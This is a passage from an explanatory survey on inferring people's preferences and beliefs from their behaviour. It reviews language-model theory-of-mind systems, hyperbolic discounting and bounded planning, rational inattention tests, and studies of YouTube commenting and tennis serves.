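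The researchers argue that their system must also be close to human intuition, because Baker and colleagues had found that people's judgements agree with those of a similar Bayesian model. This remains a guess, because the researchers collected no human judgements on their own task.

In a less artificial example, Carol wants to choose a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday. She sees Alice eat four times, but on three of those occasions illness or a lack of options keeps Alice from eating what she likes. When prompted directly, GPT-4o assigned 62% probability to a taste for plain or comforting food and 5% to Alice's real tastes for Thai and Indian. Inverse planning raised the 5% to 37%, because eating what is available is weak evidence of what one would choose. A language model played Alice, and this was a single demonstration.

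*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to choose the structure of the probabilistic model. For each question, the language model selects which unknowns to include, such as a belief, a goal or an observation, then proposes values for them and estimates the probabilities that connect them. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another unknown or includes an earlier part of the story.

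In one story, a florist named Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. AutoToM's first model contains only the roses, her observations and her beliefs, and it gives a 50% chance that she still thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and her actions. She keeps arranging her bouquet, which makes sense only if she thinks the roses are fresh.

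AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version whose structure the researchers specified by hand. Its rule for when to stop scores a model by the certainty of its answer, minus a penalty for each unknown included. This is a weakness because a model that omits something important can still pass if its answer is confident. The researchers acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant unknown.

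### Where these systems stand in late 2026

In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) control which evidence such a system may use. Their program, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. It raises or lowers the language model's probability estimates according to whether that character's record supports them. In stories where someone moves an object while a character is away, keeping these records raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%. The program correctly identified the object's real location in every case, with or without the records.

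The table shows results on MMToM-QA. The systems used different language models, and some used only the text, so the rows are not a strict ranking.

| System | What the language model supplies | Accuracy | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM (2024) | Probability of each action | 76.7% | 44.0% (GPT-4V) |
| Scalable Bayesian planner (2025), text only | Probability of each action, from a larger model | 77.8% | 61.5% (DeepSeek-R1) |
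| Augmented inverse planning (2025), goals only, text only | Probability of each action | 67.5% | 34.0% (GPT-4) |
| AutoToM (2025) | Unknowns, their values and all probabilities | 75.5% | 44.0% (GPT-4o) |
| PIP-ToM (2026) | As in AutoToM, with adjusted probabilities | 95.0% | 44.0% (GPT-4o) |
| PIP-ToM (2026) | As in AutoToM, with adjusted probabilities | 95.5% | 73.8% (GPT-5.4) |

AutoToM scored higher, at 83.0%, when Liao and colleagues ran it themselves, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. PDDL-Mind, which translates each story into formal states and actions and checks every change, scored 88.4% using only text.

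Average scores hide a large gap between how well GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, infers beliefs and how well it infers desires. Prompted directly, it answered 98.0% of questions about beliefs correctly, about the same as people, but only 49.7% of questions about what the person wanted, no better than guessing. PIP-ToM raised its score on the questions about desires to 91.3%, slightly above the human figure of 88.5%.

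Even so, answering these questions is much easier than estimating a utility function. The system only has to choose which of two objects someone is looking for, and each type of question in the benchmark is designed around a particular right answer. A correct choice doesn't show how much the person wants the object, or what they would give up to get it. The food-truck model at least estimates a value for each truck.

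PIP-ToM's scores also can't serve as the observer's posterior. The system adjusts them using rules of thumb, and Liao and colleagues warn that the scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. When the system gives a score of 0.9, it may not be right nine times in ten, so a robot could not rely on that score to decide whether to fetch the wine or ask first.

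## Agents with biases and limited planning

The food-truck model could not explain why a student would take the long way round a building. One explanation, from Evans and colleagues, is that people sometimes take a longer route to avoid walking past a temptation. Someone who does this expects to make a particular mistake and plans to avoid it. An observer needs a model of the mistakes people predictably make to recognise such a plan.

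### Random and systematic errors

Under the softmax rule, the better of two options has a probability of at least one half, whatever the value of α. If Fred, the smoker who wishes to quit, smokes on 95 occasions out of 100, an observer who uses this rule must conclude that he values smoking more than not smoking, by log(95/5), or about 2.9, when α is 1. A longer record only makes the observer more certain, because Fred errs in the same direction every time and his errors don't average out as random ones would.

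The rule also fails when people regularly reverse their choices. A talk by Evans and colleagues gives the example of someone who wants at night to get up early but wants in the morning to sleep in. Suppose she sets an alarm every evening and turns it off every morning. If an observer assumes that the same utilities govern both choices and gives probability p to the choice in favour of getting up, the choice against it has probability 1 − p. Each day's pair of choices then has probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of a quarter when p = 1/2. The observer will therefore conclude that she is indifferent or chooses at random, even though her behaviour is perfectly regular.

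Systematic errors can come from a bias or from a bound on computation. Unlimited time to think would reduce the errors caused by a bound, but it would not eliminate those caused by a bias. Evans and colleagues' examples of biases are the reversal above and the patterns described by prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge risks and losses. Their examples of bounds are forgetting and limited ability to compute. A calculator or a reminder may be enough to help someone with a bound, but the woman with the alarm clock has a bias, which more information about mornings wouldn't correct.

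### Hyperbolic discounting

Most models with a discount factor use exponential discounting, which multiplies a utility by the same factor for every step of delay. An agent that discounts this way never changes its mind just because time has passed, since the relative weights of tomorrow and the day after stay the same. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a utility at delay d by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

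where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k at 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent would rather wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, a result that economists trace to Strotz (1955).

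An agent whose preferences will change also has to predict its later choices, and may predict them wrongly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of such a change. Buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a utility t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone deciding whether to buy. Once she is in the gym with a membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home, which has a utility of 0.

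| Agent | What it assumes about its later choices | What it does | Total utility without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will follow today's plan | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | It will choose as it really will | Goes home without buying | 0 |
| Resolute | It can hold itself to today's plan, and does | Buys the membership and exercises | 13 |

The Naive and Sophisticated agents differ in one line of code. This program leaves out noise and sets k at 1.

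```python
GYM = {"start": {"buy": (-1, "gym"), "go home": (0, None)},
       "gym":   {"exercise": (-16, "after"), "go home": (0, None)},
       "after": {"enjoy": (30, None)}}

def choose(state, delay, naive):
    return max(GYM[state], key=lambda a: value(state, a, delay, naive))

def value(state, action, delay, naive):
    utility, following = GYM[state][action]
    total = utility / (1 + delay)
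    if following:
        later = choose(following, delay + 1 if naive else 0, naive)
        total += value(following, later, delay + 1, naive)
    return total
```

When the agent acts, its delay is zero. The Naive agent assumes that its later self will see the gym as a future event, as it does today, so it passes `delay + 1` to `choose`. The Sophisticated agent passes 0 because its later self will already be at the gym. Both agents then value the later action from the present.

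The Sophisticated agent predicts its bias, so it avoids wasting the membership fee, but it still has the bias and misses the 13 it could have had. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) attributes this to selfishness, since the agent is realistic about its later selves but still favours the present one. The same paper cites extensive evidence that people sometimes predict their bias and sometimes don't, depending on the context, so an observer can't know in advance which kind of agent they are watching.

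### Adding beliefs

Evans and colleagues combine this bias with uncertainty about the world. In the notation used so far, an agent with belief b values action a at delay d as

$$EU_{b,d}(a)=\sum_s b(s)\left[\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',o',a'}\left[EU_{b',d+1}(a')\right]\right]$$

and chooses by the softmax rule, with d at zero. Here o′ is what the agent will observe in the next state, and b′ is its belief after that observation. The Naive agent draws its next action a′ from the choice probabilities for delay d + 1, and the Sophisticated agent draws it from those for delay zero. Both update their beliefs correctly. When k is zero, the two rules coincide and the agent is the ordinary softmax agent in a POMDP.

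The observer describes a possible agent by five quantities:

$$\theta = (b_0,\,U,\,Y,\,k,\,\alpha)$$

The unknown θ consists of the agent's starting belief, utility function, type, discount rate and noise level. The type Y is Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting. The posterior is P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ)P(θ), as in the earlier inversion formula, but θ now also includes the type and discount rate. Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid and calculated the posterior exactly.

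As with Fred, the observer has to decide what counts as a preference. This model treats undiscounted utility as the person's preference and discounting as a distortion of it. An economist who saw impatience as just another preference could fit the same equations to the same behaviour and describe the person as getting what they wanted.

### The café and the doughnut shop

In Evans and colleagues' street map, a doughnut chain has two branches, one slightly nearer to the starting point and the other beside the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The Naive walker sets off along that route but turns off just before the café to eat at the farther doughnut shop. Her choice is puzzling whichever food she prefers, because a doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch and a café lover would have kept walking.

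To see how the bias produces this path, suppose a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −4 one step later, while a café meal is worth 2 when she eats it and 12 one step later. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 6 in total and the meal 14. The nearer doughnut shop is four steps away, the farther one five, and the café seven. With k = 1, the discounted values change as she walks.

| Steps walked | Farther doughnut shop | Café |
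|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 2.90 |

At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 1.33 to her, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the farther shop, the doughnut is worth more to her, and she goes in.

The Sophisticated walker foresees this. She knows that the short route will end in a doughnut worth 1.10 to her now, which is less than the 1.33 she would get from the nearer shop. If an eight-step route to the café avoids both shops, she takes it because it is worth 1.42. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

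We can infer something about her tastes from either path. With the other numbers fixed, she takes the Naive path only if the later part of the café meal is worth between 9.75 and 15.8. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it she would have resisted the farther one. The range for the Sophisticated path is 11.1 to 15.8. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their posterior. If the walker is Naive, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

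Ignorance is another possible explanation of the long route, which also passes a noodle shop. If the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it, she might have been on her way there and settled for the café. Her belief and her taste are then dependent in the posterior, as in the lunch example.

In a third example, the same walker appears in three episodes. She eats doughnuts in two of them and takes the long route to the café in the other. Evans and colleagues infer a posterior probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this rises if the observer's prior gives less weight to high noise. An observer who leaves out time inconsistency concludes that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the long walk as noise. Counting choices can therefore give the wrong answer even in an ordinary situation. But 0.59 is a modest probability, and it depends on the priors and only three episodes.

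### Three experiments on human judgement

Evans and colleagues then asked whether people interpret these walks in the same way. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either the Naive or the Sophisticated path. They knew that the walker was well informed, and they had watched two earlier episodes that suggested she preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the Naive path and avoiding temptation scored highest for the Sophisticated one, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks.

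The result is easy to believe, but the design helped it along. The earlier episodes had told people what the walker liked, which removed the most obvious rival explanation, and the list of answers put the idea of temptation in front of them. (The explanations did come from a pilot study in which people wrote their own.)

The second experiment removed this help. People saw one path with no earlier episodes, did not know whether the walker was well informed, and explained her behaviour in their own words. Thirty-one people saw the Naive path and 40 saw the Sophisticated one. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the farther doughnut shop better, more often than temptation.

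The model also favoured preferences and false beliefs over time inconsistency. A Naive walker takes this path only if her utilities fall within a narrow range, so the path is improbable even if the observer knows that she is Naive. A preference for the farther shop explains the same path over a much wider range of utilities. People and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for both paths, but this was a lenient test because there were only four categories, one of which was "other".

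In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and were asked which food the walker preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 59%. They report a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but for 27 people out of 50, 7 points is one standard error, and a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The result is therefore compatible with an even split, which is what guessing would produce.

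The result counts against the idea that people simply tally choices, since nearly everyone would then have answered "doughnuts". It is weak evidence about whether they reason as the model does. The two percentages also measure different things, because 59% is one observer's confidence and 54% is the share of people who gave a particular answer. As with the food trucks, nobody measured a real walker's tastes, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

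### Different people behind the same behaviour

More data would narrow the posterior, but Skalse and Abate prove that it can't always reveal what a hyperbolic discounter wants. In the gym example, a Naive agent with the utilities above prefers buying the membership by 1 unit of utility, and once inside prefers going home by 1. Suppose another person enjoys buying the membership, which is worth 1 to him, and gets a utility of −1 from exercise, with no later benefit. He also prefers buying by 1 and going home by 1. With softmax noise, the two people make each choice with the same probabilities, so watching them for longer can't tell them apart.

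They need opposite advice, because the person with the original utilities would gain 13 from the whole plan, while the man who likes buying memberships is better off skipping the exercise. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in nearly every environment with a fixed end when the observer wants to know what the agent would do under a different discount rule. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts.

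The theorem concerns behaviour in one fixed environment, but an observer who can change when people choose may learn more. If both people had to commit today to exercising tomorrow, exercise would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the person who wants to be fit and −0.5 to the other, so only the first would tend to sign up. Choices made in advance, like the smokers' nicotine patches, are therefore especially useful evidence about someone prone to temptation.

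### Limits on planning

A simple way to model limited planning is to let the agent look only n steps ahead. Skalse and Abate write this as another discount function, which gives full weight to utilities up to delay n and none to later ones. With n = 1, an agent at the gym sees the membership fee and the exercise but not the benefits, so it goes home without buying a membership. If someone gave it a free membership and led it inside, it would see the benefits and exercise, since exercising would then be worth −16 + 30 = 14. The Naive discounter, by contrast, buys the membership and doesn't use it. An observer who saw only the short-sighted agent walk away would conclude that it dislikes the gym.

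Forgetting affects the agent's belief instead of its plan. In the lunch example, if the agent saw the light on but forgot it, its belief would fall from 0.43 back to 0.2, and it would often go to the café. Earlier, an observer who knew the light was on and saw the agent go to the café gave a 22% chance that an open market was worth 10 to the agent. If there is an even chance that the agent forgot the light on the way, the observer should give a 35% chance instead. Forgetting would also explain why an agent looks at the same light twice, which would be pointless with a perfect memory.

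A fixed planning horizon works badly when all the reward comes at the end. If the goal is ten steps away and the agent looks only three steps ahead, every action seems equally good and the agent wanders at random. People usually head in roughly the right direction and work out the details later. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that does this.

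Their agent searches for a plan by exploring possible future states. It prefers states with a low total of steps taken and estimated distance remaining, but a softmax rule makes the search somewhat random. The search is also limited, because it may end after any state the agent explores. With the settings in their main experiments, the agent explores 38 states on average. It then carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

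An agent with limited planning can fail to reach its goal. In one puzzle, the agent wants a gem behind locked doors, and each key opens one door. It uses its first key on the first door in its way, without realising that it needs to collect the two keys at the bottom of the maze. Many methods for recognising plans assume that the agent can always reach its goal, so they can't explain this failure. An observer who allows for limited search can take the wasted key as evidence that the agent wanted that gem.

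To infer the goal, the observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed action, it reweights the hypotheses by how well they fit, discards the poor ones and extends a plan only if it has run out. It also tries replacing some plans from the point where they began to diverge from the behaviour. Because the agent plans only a little at a time, the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

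Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, with a model observer that assumes perfect planning and softmax noise in each action. Eight people watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, against 0.51 for the softmax observer. When the agent turned back to fetch a key, people changed their minds about its goal, but the softmax observer's probabilities shifted slowly because it treated turning back as random error. The gap is large, but with only eight participants this is a pilot study.

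The accuracy results are more mixed. A softmax observer that had to plan for itself failed badly on three of four tasks, mostly because it couldn't finish the computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that was given, unrealistically, advance knowledge of which states the agent would visit. Three quarters of the way through a path, this version identified the goal more often than their own method on all four tasks, though their method was better after the first quarter on three of them. The main practical advantage of their method is therefore that it reaches good answers early and with little computation. On the gem puzzle it took under a second per step, while the softmax observer without advance knowledge took about 150 seconds.

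They also recorded five people solving puzzles. The method identified the right gem 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the right word in a block-stacking task 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is better evidence than the simulations, whose agents were programmed to plan as the model assumes. But as with the benchmark questions about people searching a home, the observer only had to choose from a short list of goals. The agents could also see the whole puzzle, so their failures came from poor planning, not false beliefs.

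### Paying for information

Some apparent mistakes are sensible. A shopper who doesn't compare every price may miss the cheapest one and still have spent her time well. In a POMDP, the observation function O is fixed. In models of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, the agent chooses O for itself and pays a cost K(O) for it:

$$\max_O \left\{\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \sum_s b^o(s)\,U(s,a) \;-\; K(O)\right\}$$

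Here bᵒ is the agent's belief after observation o. The sum is the expected utility of acting on what the agent sees. A more informative O raises this utility but has a higher cost. Sims measured the cost by Shannon mutual information, the average amount by which the observation reduces the agent's uncertainty.

An observer can test this model without knowing the utilities, the observations or the cost. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive, as Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. The observer therefore records how often the agent takes each action in each state. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, identified two tests that such data must pass to be consistent with an agent that acquires costly information optimally.

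One test, "no improving action switches", checks whether the agent makes good use of what it has learned. For each action the agent takes, no other action should have a higher expected utility, given how probable each state is when the agent takes that action. Suppose the market is open on half of all days, the café is worth 4 and a closed market is worth 2. The observer doesn't know what an open market is worth to Maya or Leo.

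| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the market on open days | 80% | 60% |
| Goes to the market on closed days | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that the market is open, given a trip to the market | 67% | 43% |
| Chance that the market is open, given a trip to the café | 25% | 67% |
| Worth of an open market that justifies the market trips | At least 5 | At least 6.67 |
| Worth of an open market that justifies the café trips | At most 10 | At most 5 |

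Maya passes if an open market is worth between 5 and 10 to her. She goes on 40% of the days when the market is closed, but avoiding those trips might not be worth checking more carefully. Leo fails whatever an open market is worth to him, because the value would have to be both above 6.67 and below 5. He goes more often when the market is closed than when it is open, so he would do better to reverse his choices.

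If the observer also assumes Sims's cost, Maya's choices determine a single value for an open market. Under that cost, the difference in utility between two actions in a state is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability given one action to its probability given the other. On closed days the difference is −2 and the logarithm is log(0.33/0.75), or −0.81, so each unit of the logarithm corresponds to 2.47 units of utility. On open days the logarithm is log(0.67/0.25), or 0.98, so an open market is worth 2.4 more than the café, or about 6.4.

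The other test, "no improving attention cycles", compares several decision problems. Suppose a person guesses whether the market is open, for a prize worth 2 on some days and 10 on others. She is right 90% of the time when the prize is 2 and 60% of the time when it is 10.

| | Prize worth 2 | Prize worth 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention as observed | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 | 7.8 |
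| Attention swapped | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 10.2 |

If she swapped her careful and careless ways of looking, her total expected winnings would rise by 2.4 and her total information cost would stay the same, because she would still use each way once. No information cost can therefore explain her behaviour. If she were instead right 60% of the time for the small prize and 90% for the large one, she would pass the test, and looking carefully would have to cost between 0.6 and 3 more than looking carelessly.

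The test needs at least two decision problems, as Krishnamurthy points out, because with only one there is nothing to swap. It also assumes that the agent starts with the same belief and faces the same information costs in each problem. The test is much weaker when the observer doesn't know the prizes. An observer who saw only the 90% and the 60% would conclude that the person valued the prize worth 2 at least as much as the one worth 10, and would not reject the model.

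### Comments on YouTube

The largest application in this line of work has that weakness. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, analysed about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. They treated all the users who responded to videos in a category, such as music or news, as one agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The agent had six possible actions, defined by whether the video had at least 100 comments after two days and whether its likes and dislikes were negative, neutral or positive overall.

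Hoiles and colleagues applied both tests to every pair among 18 video categories. Of the 153 pairs, 45 passed the general test, which doesn't restrict the form of the information cost. These were all the pairs among ten categories, which contained 90% of the videos. Only two categories passed the test with Sims's cost. The eight categories that failed the general test came close to passing it, and they conclude that commenting is approximately rational in all 18.

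That conclusion is generous, because the utilities could take any values that fit the data. An agent that values everything equally would pass the tests as written with any data, so the failures depend on some further restriction that rules out such agents. When Hoiles and colleagues dropped the attention test and kept only the action test, all 18 categories passed. But the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85, which is some evidence that the attention test adds information.

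Hoiles and colleagues also report that their utilities predict commenting with 83% accuracy. They numbered the six actions from 1 to 6 and predicted the most common action for popular and unpopular videos in each of nine categories. The prediction was within two places of the right number in 15 of these 18 cases and exactly right in five. Always predicting action 5 (many comments with neutral sentiment) would have been within two places in 17 cases and exactly right in eight, although this would have required knowing in advance which action to pick.

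The study's main finding about preferences is that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But the action is a total for the whole group, and a video with more viewers will collect more comments even if each viewer is no more inclined to write one. In these data, comments grew slightly more slowly than views. The estimated utility may therefore describe the size of the audience rather than what viewers want.

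## Agents who misunderstand or are still learning their environment

The biased agents in Evans and colleagues' model update their beliefs correctly, so their mistakes come from how they plan. An agent can also plan perfectly but do badly because it is wrong about its environment.

### Four mistakes behind one walk

In the lunch example, an exact agent that sees the light on gives the market a 43% chance of being open and goes there. Suppose the agent sees the light on but goes to the café. It may value the market less than the observer thinks. Or it may still value an open market at 10 but have made one of four mistakes, each of which keeps its estimate of the chance that the market is open below the 25% needed to justify the trip.

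The agent may have the wrong prior, thinking that the market opens one day in twenty when it opens one day in five. It may have a wrong model of what its actions do, overestimating how long the walk takes and so thinking that an open market has an even chance of closing before it gets there. It may have a wrong model of its observations, thinking that the cleaners leave the light on 80% of the time when they leave it on 30% of the time. Or it may know all these facts and fail to apply Bayes' rule. The agent in the last row of the table gives the light a fifth of its proper weight, so its odds rise by a factor of 3 to the power 0.2, or 1.25, when they should triple.

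| Mistake | Chance it gives of finding the market open | What would send it to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | 14% | Learning that the market opens one day in five |
| Wrong model of actions | 21% | A lift that gets it there at once |
| Wrong model of observations | 22% | Learning that the cleaners leave the light on 30% of the time |
| Too little weight on evidence | 24% | Learning that the market is open on 43% of days when the light is on |

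Each of the first three remedies helps only the agent whose mistake it corrects. The agent that underweights evidence would still go to the café after all three, because it needs someone else to do the calculation. Doing the calculation for the agent would also help one with a wrong prior or a wrong model of observations, so the observer should try that remedy last.

An observer who can only watch learns less. Suppose the second light comes on too. Three of the agents now go to the market, including the one with the wrong prior, which puts the chance at 32%. The agent that distrusts the lights puts it at 24% and stays away, because it misreads the new evidence as it misread the old. More evidence of the same kind can correct a wrong prior but may do little to correct an agent's misunderstanding of that evidence.

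*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a framework that can represent all four mistakes. It divides the agent into a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. The agent's transition and observation functions can differ from the true ones, and its belief updates can depart from Bayes' rule. Nearly all the earlier methods reviewed in the paper assumed an agent close to ideal and summarised its behaviour with a single utility function.

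### Inferring how an agent thinks the world works

Wu and colleagues' foraging agent was wrong about how often food appeared, and the observer inferred both this mistaken belief and the agent's utilities. The problem is easier if the observer starts with tasks whose goals are known. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine used such tasks to learn people's internal models of how their actions worked, then used these models in other tasks.

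Suppose an observer asks a woman to steer a model boat to a buoy 12 metres away. She presses the throttle four times and the boat travels 20 metres, so she must have expected each press to move it 3 metres rather than 5. Later she chooses her own destination and presses six times, sending the boat 30 metres. An observer who assumes that she understands the throttle concludes that she wanted to go 30 metres, while one who infers her expectations from the first task concludes that she wanted to go 18. A program that made the second inference could help her by taking the boat 18 metres.

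This works only if she still misunderstands the throttle. If she learned from the first overshoot that a press moves the boat 5 metres, she did want to go 30 metres, and the simpler observer is right.

When the observer doesn't know any of the goals, four presses could mean that she wanted to go 12 metres and expected 3 per press, or that she wanted to go 20 and expected 5. Estimating rewards and dynamics jointly, as Herman and colleagues did in 2016, requires some way of choosing between such explanations. Many methods for recorded data avoid this choice by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's model matches the dynamics in the records.

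Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and dynamics together, using a prior that expresses how well informed the observer thinks the agent is. In the notation used so far, with T̂ for the agent's own model of the transitions, they look for the U and T̂ that maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[\log C_{U,\hat T}(a_t;s_t)+\lambda\,\log \hat T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

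The first term measures how well an explanation accounts for the agent's actions. The second, weighted by λ, measures how well the agent's supposed model predicts what really happened. The agent may believe anything when λ is zero, but its model has to match the records when λ is very large.

The observer can apply the same prior to the agent that went to the café once. In that example, the observer thought an open market was worth either 5 or 10 to the agent, and that the agent gave the market either a 10% or a 90% chance of being open. Suppose the market's records show that it opened on 90 of the last 100 days. With λ at zero, the records have no effect, and the probability that an open market is worth 10 is 40%, as before. The probability falls to 22% when λ is 0.01 and to 2% when λ is 1, and the latter is the answer under rational expectations. The observer therefore has to judge how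 well informed the agent is.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their prior only partly solves the problem, because a high reward and an overoptimistic model can each make the same action attractive. They mainly wanted to produce policies that perform well. When λ is large, T̂ has to be accurate where there are data but is unconstrained elsewhere. The fitting procedure then makes it pessimistic about unfamiliar situations, so a policy trained on it avoids them. Their programs outperformed earlier methods on MuJoCo, a set of simulated movement tasks. But the expert may not have shared this pessimism, since it comes from the fitting procedure.

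### What tennis players believe about their serves

If the observer knows the agent's utility function, the agent's choices can reveal its beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a utility of 1 from winning a game and 0 from losing it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to infer what players believe about their own serves.

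Anderson and colleagues downloaded records of 3,587 tennis matches, containing 548,302 serves, from a website where volunteers chart matches point by point. Most of their analysis covers ten pairings of top players on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves each. A player can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. They used the records to estimate how likely each of these serves is to land in and to win the point.

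All these players vary the direction of their serves. A server who thought one direction was clearly best would always choose it, apart from occasional slips, and the estimated slips are small. The players must therefore consider the directions about equally good, but the records suggest that they are not. Anderson and colleagues compared the chance of winning a point between serve directions in every situation in a game. The largest difference for each pairing averaged 27.5 percentage points across pairings.

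The inferred beliefs are more or less wrong depending on how far ahead the observer assumes the server plans. The table compares servers who try to win the whole game with servers who think only about the current point.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Believed chance, planning for the game | Believed chance, planning for the point | Estimated chance with the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
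| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% | 87% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

Murray wins 72% of his service games against Djokovic, but if he plans for the whole game, his serves make sense only if he thinks he wins 58%. If he plans only for the current point, he can be right about his overall chances but wrong about which serves are better. Anderson and colleagues reject planning for the whole game for nearly all of the ten pairings. Planning for the point fitted best in four pairings, planning only for the current serve in three, and planning for the game in one. In the other two, a model with no assumption about planning fitted best.

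They conclude that wrong beliefs are the main reason the players choose their serves poorly, since their choices are close to optimal given those beliefs. The potential gains are large because small advantages add up over a game. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%. The estimates assume that the receiver doesn't notice the new pattern of serves and adapt, so a player who followed the advice would probably gain less.

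Other researchers disagree that the directions differ so much. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to those predicted by game theory, which says that every direction a player uses should be equally good. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their own analysis allowing a serve's success to depend on the directions of earlier serves. When they allow for this, they reject the hypothesis of equal chances of winning a point for nine of the ten pairings, compared with only two when they don't. Yet they found no significant effect of earlier serves on success in eight of the ten pairings.

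They also tested the recommended serves against 500 random variations of the estimated chances, and the gains held up. But they centred these variations on the same estimates that produced the recommendations, so the gains may still be too optimistic. The data are therefore better evidence that the players' beliefs contained some error than of how large that error was.

The conclusion also depends on players caring only about winning. A player with accurate beliefs might choose the same serves because he enjoys hitting spectacular ones or wants to spare a sore shoulder. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what a player privately knows about his health or stamina.

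### What people believe in a simple experiment

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell subjects everything they need to calculate the right belief. El-Gamal and Grether did this in the 1990s with students in California. Each student knew that two-thirds of the balls in bingo cage A had a certain mark and half of those in cage B did. A die roll selected one of the cages, with a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 for A. The students didn't see which cage it was, but saw six balls drawn from it with replacement and then guessed the cage. Some students could win $10 for a correct guess.

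Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed the guesses of 221 students. Their model gives separate weights to the evidence and the prior:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{P(\text{sample}\mid A)}{P(\text{sample}\mid B)}+\beta_2\log\frac{\text{prior of }A}{\text{prior of }B}$$

Here P(A) is the student's belief after seeing the sample. Under Bayes' rule, β₀ is 0 and both weights are 1. β₁ is greater than β₂ for a person who neglects the prior and smaller for one who relies on it too heavily. The students then chose a cage by a softmax rule.

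A typical student gave too much weight to both the evidence (an estimated 2.38) and the prior (1.86). If the cages are equally likely beforehand and all six balls have the mark, the correct probability for A is 85%, but these weights give 98%.

Even with these distorted weights, the cage that seems more likely to a student is the one a perfect Bayesian would pick, for every possible sample and all three priors. The students still made mistakes, which the model represents as noise in their choices. Their chance of guessing correctly was 92 to 94% of a perfect Bayesian's.

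The estimates also depend on where noise enters the model. Mu and colleagues tried a version in which students make random errors when calculating their beliefs and then always pick the cage that seems more likely. The estimated weights were 1.05 and 0.97, very close to Bayes' rule, but this version fitted the choices less well.

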